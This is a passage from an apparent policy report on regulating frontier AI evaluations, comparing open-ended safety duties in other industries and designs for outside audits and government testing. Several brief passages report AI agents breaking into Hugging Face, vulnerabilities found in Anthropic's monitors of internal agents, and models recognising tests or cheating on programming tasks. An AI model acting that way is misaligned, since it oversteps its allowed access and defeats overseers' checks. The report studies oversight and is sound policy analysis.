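- Rigorous: the evaluators follow measurement science, so that the results are valid and reliable.

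Mougan and colleagues wrote mainly about what a regulator may demand, but they note that their criteria fit the Code's requirements for evaluations. The AI Office could therefore also apply them to a test that a company has chosen. The sham test fails on sensitivity, because the score would be the same whatever the model knew. Booz Allen's test without supporting software is unrealistic for any attacker who would have that software. OpenAI's use of a command-line test to judge long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex could be challenged as not specific enough.

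The AI Office could check a test's sensitivity by giving it to two models known to differ. The single-answer virology test would have failed this check, since o1 and o3 scored the same on it but scored differently in the harder format.

This answers part of the critics' complaint that an official who objects to ten attempts has to say how many would be enough. To reject a test as insensitive, the official only has to show that it could not have distinguished a dangerous model from a safe one. EU courts also allow regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments. Proportionality also protects careless companies less than it might seem to. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the developer's size and consider whether the developer caused its own constraints, so a large company that left itself a week for testing before launch could not easily plead lack of time.

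Tests can meet the criteria to different degrees, and Mougan and colleagues list the minimum amount of information a test must provide as an unsolved research problem. HonestCyberEval is unrealistic because of its hints, but a model's failure on it is still informative. A test that would detect a dangerous ability one time in ten still responds weakly to ability, so an official would struggle to reject it under these criteria. The criteria are better at excluding worthless tests than mediocre ones, and under SB 53 California's officials lack the power to reject even the worthless ones.

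## How open-ended duties have worked in other industries

Legislators gave food processors, chemical plants, banks and armed forces open-ended duties to assess their own risks long before they gave AI developers similar duties. Lawyers call this management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with two older approaches. A government can prescribe equipment or procedures, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or it can set a result, such as a maximum level of smoke, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Under management-based regulation, the government requires the company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow the plan. SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most advanced models mostly work this way.

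### When the approach should work

Prescribing procedures works best when companies resemble one another and their technology changes slowly. Requiring a result works best when officials can measure it easily. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation where neither is true, and contaminated meat is one of their examples. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and a plant may have to ship its meat before laboratory results arrive. Food processors also make products as different as milk and pizza, so no single procedure would suit them all.

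AI evaluation fits this description fairly well. Although the few frontier developers work in similar ways, their technology changes every few months, and nobody can measure how much a model has raised the chance of a biological attack.

The approach also requires officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and an expected penalty large enough to change what the company does. Coglianese and Lazer warn that judging plans may be hardest where the approach is most needed, because officials who know too little to write a detailed rule may also know too little to recognise good management.

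They also model the company's decision. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that studying its hazards will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator will force the company to fix, at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company would rather not do it. An AI developer is in much the same position if its tests might force it to delay a model.

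Officials therefore often have to check both the study and how the company responds to it. If they cannot judge the study, Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to write plans that minimise their own costs. SB 53 comes close to this situation because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks but sets no standard for how well they must assess risk.

### Factories and food plants

Massachusetts requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how they use them and plan reductions. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry it out, and the public cannot see it. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of their projects anyway. The state partly credits its law for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell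 faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable laws, so we can't tell from the state's figures how much its law contributed.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, ran a stronger test by comparing about 31,000 American manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws, before and after the laws took effect. National trends should affect both groups, so a larger improvement in the states with planning laws is better evidence that the laws worked. Plants subject to these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, possibly because plants made the cheapest improvements first.

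The figures come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a change in reporting.

Bennear's study is good evidence that an open-ended duty can change what companies do, but those companies also had a financial reason to act, since a factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it. By contrast, an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model usually faces extra costs and a delay.

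Food safety is a closer comparison because customers can rarely trace an illness to a particular plant, so a careless company may face no consequences for its mistakes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose where to control them, set limits, and keep records. Salmonella in the department's meat samples then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

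The department's own checks were less encouraging. It reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans they oversaw.

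The Food and Drug Administration inspected each seafood processor about once a year and usually looked at one product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it.

Contamination fell even though many plans were bad, perhaps because a flawed hazard analysis is still better than none. The Department of Agriculture had also set limits for Salmonella and *E. coli* and tested for them, so plants had to meet a number as well as write a plan. Coglianese and Lazer caution that the before-and-after contamination figures don't control for other causes. The food programme is therefore better evidence for combining open-ended planning with measured results than for planning alone.

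### Banks that model their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Regulators traditionally fixed how much capital each type of loan required. Under international rules introduced shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could instead use its own model to estimate each borrower's risk of default, once supervisors had approved the model. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, which made the loan more profitable.

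In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially banks that gained more from doing so. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank had predicted that 1% of a group of borrowers would default, a gap that size would mean that 1.5% to 2% did.

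Loans moved to the new system at different times, which let the researchers compare loans made under the banks' own models with the others. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money, although the rules required less capital for them. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk when they set prices. An unexpected recession could explain why the models were too optimistic, but not why they were most optimistic where optimism benefited banks most.

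This is the strongest measured support for the critics' incentive argument. Modellers could have produced this result without falsifying any figures, by choosing the data, time period and statistical method, much as an AI developer chooses an evaluation's questions, budget and scoring rule. The banking supervisors were far more experienced than today's AI regulators.

A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), argues for simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which require capital in proportion to a bank's total lending and other exposures, however safe the bank thinks they are. The AI equivalent would be to require certain safeguards for every model above a computing threshold, whatever its evaluation results. That would remove the reward for a low score, but it would also burden developers of harmless models, just as a leverage ratio penalises a bank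 that lends only to safe borrowers.

Banks' estimates are easier to check than AI developers' estimates. Banks make thousands of loans, and the defaults can be counted within a few years, so researchers could measure the banks' bias. There is no such record for checking a developer's estimate of how much its model helps a would-be poisoner, so a similar bias in AI evaluations could go unnoticed for much longer.

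### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. Regulations had required a safety case for the aircraft, much like the ones Schuett and colleagues suggest for AI models. The official review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

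BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case between 2001 and 2004. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard. The review found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way. The Ministry of Defence's project team then classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

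The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the exercise became box-ticking. This comes close to meeting the earlier test for compliance theater, because approval seems to have depended very little on what the analysis found. The analysis had identified the hazard and listed it as H73, but nobody with authority followed it up.

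*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described wider faults in military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote long documents in obscure language. The documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Few of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already made similar complaints about the railways, including that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

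An accident inquiry starts from a failure, so it can't show how often safety cases go wrong. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. The 2017 speech calls them "invaluable", and the review recommended making them shorter and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for safety cases on British military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

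Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces and their regulator, rather than the manufacturers, to write the documents, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. This is hard to copy in AI because the company that builds a model usually runs it too. The nearest equivalent to the Nimrod's ground crew may be staff who watch the model every day, such as the teams that monitor misuse or supervise internal agents. A law could require them to contribute to the risk assessment.

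Developers also risk assuming that a model is "safe anyway." Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company can skip outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The Code sets conditions for this comparison, but the comparison still relies on the earlier assessment having been sound.

### Volkswagen and the fixed test

Precise rules can also fail. American law sets a numerical limit on the nitrogen oxides a car may emit, and Volkswagen's diesel cars met it in the regulators' standard laboratory test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the emissions controls only while the test was running. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million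 vehicles worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University, rather than regulators, discovered the discrepancy in 2014. Working for a nonprofit, they drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with equipment on board to measure emissions, and compared the results with the legal limit. The EU has since added on-road tests to its own procedure.

The fixed limit made the cheating much easier to prove, though it didn't prevent it. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A company required to test its emissions "adequately" could have spent years arguing that its own procedure was reasonable.

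The problem is harder for AI developers, because a model may recognise a test without anyone having trained it to. Checking behaviour in real use, the remedy for cars, also works only partly for AI. A car produces exhaust on every journey, so a few drives reveal a problem, whereas a model might help with a weapon in one conversation out of many millions. Real-use checks are therefore better suited to common behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, than to rare and catastrophic misuse.

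### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, specifies how to measure bias in hiring software. Employers that use certain software to select or score job applicants must have it independently audited every year and publish the results by sex and race. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

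Few employers published audit reports or the notices they must give applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each company. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same program and have different legal duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that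 when there is no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law, was exempt or used no software.

Employers also had a reason not to publish low ratios, since doing so could invite a discrimination lawsuit that might cost far more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

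Fixing the measure also left plenty of room for choice within each audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Their larger sample was less flattering, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but they found worse problems in how auditors had produced the numbers:

- Some audits used invented "test data", including scores from a random-number generator. An audit of random scores should find no bias however unfair the software is.
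- An employer could rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same software, even if it contributed little or none itself.
- In 83% of audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If the missing applicants all belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.
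- More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which the law's own definition makes impossible.

Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger civil rights protections. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

The city agency in charge of the law missed most of this. It relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The agency had particular trouble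 when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

The six cases differ in whether anyone could measure the outcome, whether officials could judge the work, what consequences the company faced for bad work, and who decided whether the duty applied. The table compares them with the two main AI regimes.

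| Duty | Outcome outsiders can measure | Could officials judge the work? | Cost of doing it badly | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts pollution plans | Reported toxic releases | Partly, through certified planners | Lost savings on materials | The law, by quantity of chemicals |
| Meat safety plans | Salmonella in samples | Seldom, for the plan itself | Official penalties | The law |
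| Bank risk models | Loan defaults, years later | Yes, but they missed the bias | Less than the capital saved | The bank, if it opted to use its own model |
| Nimrod safety case | None before the crash | The adviser didn't read it | None before the crash | The regulations |
| Volkswagen emissions | Exhaust on the road | Only in the laboratory at first | $4.3 billion in US penalties | The law |
| New York hiring audits | Impact ratios, often incomplete | Rarely | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | The employer |
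| EU rules for advanced models | Some incidents | The AI Office receives full reports | Enforcement began only in 2026 | The law, mainly by computing power |
| California's SB 53 | Some incidents | No official receives full reports | Up to $1 million per violation | The law, by computing power and revenue |

AI laws have largely avoided New York's worst mistake. A developer can't escape SB 53 by saying that its staff give the model little weight, because the law's coverage depends on computing power and revenue. But companies have still decided for themselves whether their own promises applied. OpenAI argued that a safeguard in its framework applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Google argued that an upgraded model was still the old one, and xAI argued that its honesty limit did not cover a coding model. A law could reduce this discretion by making companies ask the regulator before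 they rely on such an exemption.

AI regulators would also have fewer companies to oversee. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat plants, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected, which implies a total of around 5,000. The drafting chairs of the EU's Code expected its safety obligations to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Coglianese and Lazer advise regulators to examine plans early when it is unclear what a good plan looks like and companies have reasons to hide data. Both are true of AI. A small office could read every plan closely, but its staff would need the skill to judge them, which the meat inspectors lacked for hazard analyses even though they were on site every day.

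Outcomes are harder to measure. Hacking is the most promising area because attacks leave victims and records, and regulators could use incident counts somewhat as the Department of Agriculture used Salmonella tests. But companies don't disclose every incident they know of, as California alleges of OpenAI. For biological weapons, there may be no incident to count until a catastrophe, so the Nimrod is the closer comparison. For that risk, regulators would have to rely on the quality of the testing, and therefore on the inspector.

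AI evaluation laws differ most from the encouraging cases in their consequences for companies. Pollution planning worked partly because many plants gained from what they found, whereas thorough AI testing is more likely to cost the developer money. A New York employer would pay at most $547,500 for a full year of a single violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is about twice that, though frontier developers are far larger than most employers. The Volkswagen penalties were thousands of times higher than SB 53's maximum, and they followed the breach of a published numerical limit.

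## Whether outside auditors and government testers solve the problem

The adviser who signed off the Nimrod's safety case worked for neither the manufacturer nor the air force, and New York's hiring auditors were at least nominally independent of the employers. A third camp in the dispute over AI evaluation still thinks that who judges the testing matters more than what the statute lists. On this view, legislators could leave the methods open as long as somebody other than the developer checks the work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 authors, makes the fullest case for this and argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Some of its authors work for groups that test or rate AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they could gain work if audits became compulsory.

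Legislators and researchers have produced four designs: compliance audits, testing by outsiders, testing by governments, and licensed private regulators. Each moves some judgement from the developer to someone else.

| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Who gains the discretion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | The auditor | Law, with audits from 2028 |
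| California verifiers | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The verifier and the agency that approves it | Law, but nobody has to hire one |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Whether a model poses catastrophic risks | Probably the evaluator | Not yet law |
| Embedded assessors | Safeguards on AI that the company uses internally | The assessor, within agreed terms | Two pilots and some promises |
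| EU AI Office | Documents and models | Officials | Powers since August 2026 |
| US classified tests | Hacking ability | Mainly the head of one agency | Voluntary |
| Licensed private regulators | Results that the government specifies | The private regulator | Proposal |

### Audits against a company's own framework

Illinois passed the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large developers as California's SB 53 and requires the same kind of self-written framework. But from 1 January 2028, each developer must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer that skips the audit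 faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The Act does not define "substantially". Suppose a framework promises 1,000 attempts at every hacking task, and the developer makes 1,000 at most of them but 100 at the five hardest. One auditor could call that substantial compliance, while another could call it a material deviation because the hardest tasks are the ones that matter.

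Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to written rules that professional bodies maintain. AI has no comparable rules. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), from a group that campaigns for AI laws, describes NIST's voluntary risk-management framework as the only generally recognised framework. It doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough.

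Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill for this reason, and called the audit premature while there were no certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that everybody has until 2028 to prepare and that the law will create demand for auditors and standards. It also defends the audit as modest, because the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework and doesn't judge the model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

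That modesty makes the audit workable, but any gap in the framework becomes a gap in the audit. The Center itself warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Companies already have a reason to write vaguely, since a court may read the framework. The audit gives them another, because a company that narrowly misses a precise promise might end up with a deviation on its public record. A company with two documents, as Anthropic has, could also give the auditor only the less detailed one, written for legal compliance.

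A compliance audit, which checks that a developer ran its test, is of little use unless the test is good. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and there is a 20% chance that the developer reported a clean result without running its test. If the test would catch the ability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 6.5% without an audit, and to 2.4% with a perfect audit that removes any doubt that the developer ran the test. If the test would catch the ability only one time in ten, those figures are 18.7% and 18.4%.

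The Illinois auditor has one way to object to a bad test. The audit covers the Act's whole section on frameworks, which also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same good-faith exception as SB 53. An auditor who saw the raw results could therefore report a claim based on a sham test as a breach.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes audits that would go further. Auditors would compare a company's practices with industry best practice as well as with the company's own policies, and would choose their own metrics instead of validating the company's. This would close the gap only by giving auditors the discretion that developers have now, because nobody has written down what best practice is.

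### California certifies the auditors

California has started by deciding who is fit to audit. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, later than the May 2027 date in Moses's overview. The second, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of companies' compliance with state AI law. People will also be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill.

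An organisation that applies for designation proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency decides whether they are good enough, after consulting working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency can suspend a verifier for poor standards, misrepresentation or conflicts of interest.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for the audits themselves, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for emerging best practice. The enacted version has far more detail about who may audit than about what an audit must contain.

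SB 813 also doesn't oblige any developer to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers still have some reason to use it, because a court may consider a properly conducted audit as evidence if someone sues over harm that a model caused. The audit isn't conclusive, which partly answers the critics' fear that paperwork will protect companies in court.

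The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expects each state to end up with its own auditing rules while national and international standards are still developing. Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, but California's register may not open until 2029, and Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has vetted them.

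### Outsiders who run the tests

Under the second design, the outsider tests the model instead of checking the developer's records. The Massachusetts Senate has passed the strongest version of this design. Its bill would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

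The provision may never become law. The Senate attached it to a $575.4 million borrowing package. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July. The House had already passed its own version, which has no rules for frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. Six legislators, including Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, began negotiating on 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

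Developers disagree about the provision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports it, along with the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project. OpenAI objects. Its policy executives warned of "fragmented oversight" around the country and suggested that Massachusetts consider annual audits like those in Illinois. Fragmentation is a real problem, since several states could each send their own evaluators to the same company. But the audits OpenAI prefers would also let OpenAI choose the tests.

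Independent testing addresses the weakness that a compliance audit can't, because an outsider who designs the test and does the elicitation has no financial reason to stop at ten attempts. The result can still be hard to interpret, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed.

Embedded assessors work inside the company, usually in its offices, and see much of what its own safety staff see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two pilots so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved.

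The second pilot was much too limited for its subject. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Embedded assessment covers a risk that tests before release miss. Models can cause harm while only the developer's own staff are using them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They also want assessors to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. This work would not show whether a model can help a novice make a virus, so ability tests would still be needed.

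With embedded assessors, the developer keeps more control than in the other designs, because it invites the assessors and agrees the terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised a permanent arrangement. Such promises are voluntary unless a company writes them into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse a request for information for a specific reason, which it would have to give the assessors.

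### Government testing in Europe

Governments can also do the checking themselves, and the European Union has the strongest powers to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. 高 (2026) lists the Office's powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and order a company to fix a problem under Article 93. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Fines under SB 53 are at most $1 million per violation.

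On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

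If a company can't justify a weak evaluation, officials can now run their own test. The officials then decide what the test contains, subject to the principle of proportionality and review by EU courts.

The EU unit that enforces the AI Act may have too few people to test models often. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that it has 36 staff. If the Code's safety obligations apply to 5 to 15 companies, as its drafting chairs assumed, that is two to seven people per company. They could read every report closely but probably couldn't repeat many tests, given that AISI took five months to build one simulated network. Article 92 helps a little by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

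Officials also depend on being told about problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the Office to be more active. When the attack happened in July, companies already had a duty to report serious incidents but the Office could not yet enforce it, so the next serious incident will be a fairer test of the reporting rule.

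### Classified tests in the United States

The United States has government tests that developers can decline. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

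A model that crosses the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners" (companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the arrangement and its problems.

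Keeping a test secret stops developers from training a model for it, but the public gets almost no assurance from a test whose contents, threshold and results it can't see. The tests also cover only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

Liu's main objection is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from developers, already have secure facilities, and know the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres depend on government money, so they could resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than pressure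 from the Pentagon.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the fourth design, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would write the detailed rules, run the tests and compete for customers. The government would supervise the companies and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

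Private regulators could pay well enough to hire specialists and could revise their methods faster than a legislature. Competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to reach the required result. This would keep the methods flexible, as defenders of open-ended duties want, and would address the critics' objection that developers judge themselves.

Regulatory markets depend on the government being able to measure the result. If it can't, a private regulator can attract customers by being lenient without officials knowing. These markets therefore look more promising for dealing with hacking, where officials can count incidents, than with biological weapons.

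California's SB 813 is the existing law closest to the proposal, since the state approves private bodies that use their own methods. But it doesn't set a result for them to achieve or require anyone to use them, so it lacks the target and the market that the proposal needs.

### What an audit can promise

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. An auditor who read a company's own summary and one who reran its tests might both report "no material problems found". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell such audits apart.

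At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about one particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and the paper recommends research and trials to make them so.

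The ranking shows how far current practice is from proof. Even at the second level, a company could still have misled its auditors. The levels also don't measure how strong a test is, so an auditor with complete access could be certain that a developer had run a useless evaluation exactly as described. For that reason, the paper's demand that auditors choose their own criteria matters as much as the level.

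The Illinois audit is hard to assign to a level. It resembles Level 2 because its auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need and must examine the company's controls. But they assess whether the company complied with the Act, which is a narrower question than the one the paper covers. The Act requires them to publish their method and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers could estimate the level themselves. A legislature could go further and require a minimum level, which would set how confident the auditor has to be without specifying a test.

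An audit at any level also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stop being true. Illinois requires only one audit a year, which suits a company's committees and procedures much better than its fast-changing models.

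### Who pays the auditor

Illinois developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and critics expect auditors to favour a client who can replace them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

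The researchers changed the audit rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, instead of letting auditors find their own clients, and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the factories to check the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to report falsely low readings.

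Because factories were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that auditors' incentives change what they report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the extra checks. The checks relied on remeasuring smoke from the same chimney. Nobody can remeasure a judgement such as "substantially complied", though a second team could rerun part of a model evaluation or rescore its transcripts.

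Illinois has copied only part of the remedy. Its Act forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the result. But an auditor with a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. If the fee is $2 million a year and a harsh report adds a 30% chance of losing the next five years' work, writing that report costs the auditor $3 million on average. Levi and colleagues note that the state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. The legislature could expand those fees into a central fund that pays for audits, and let the state assign the auditors.

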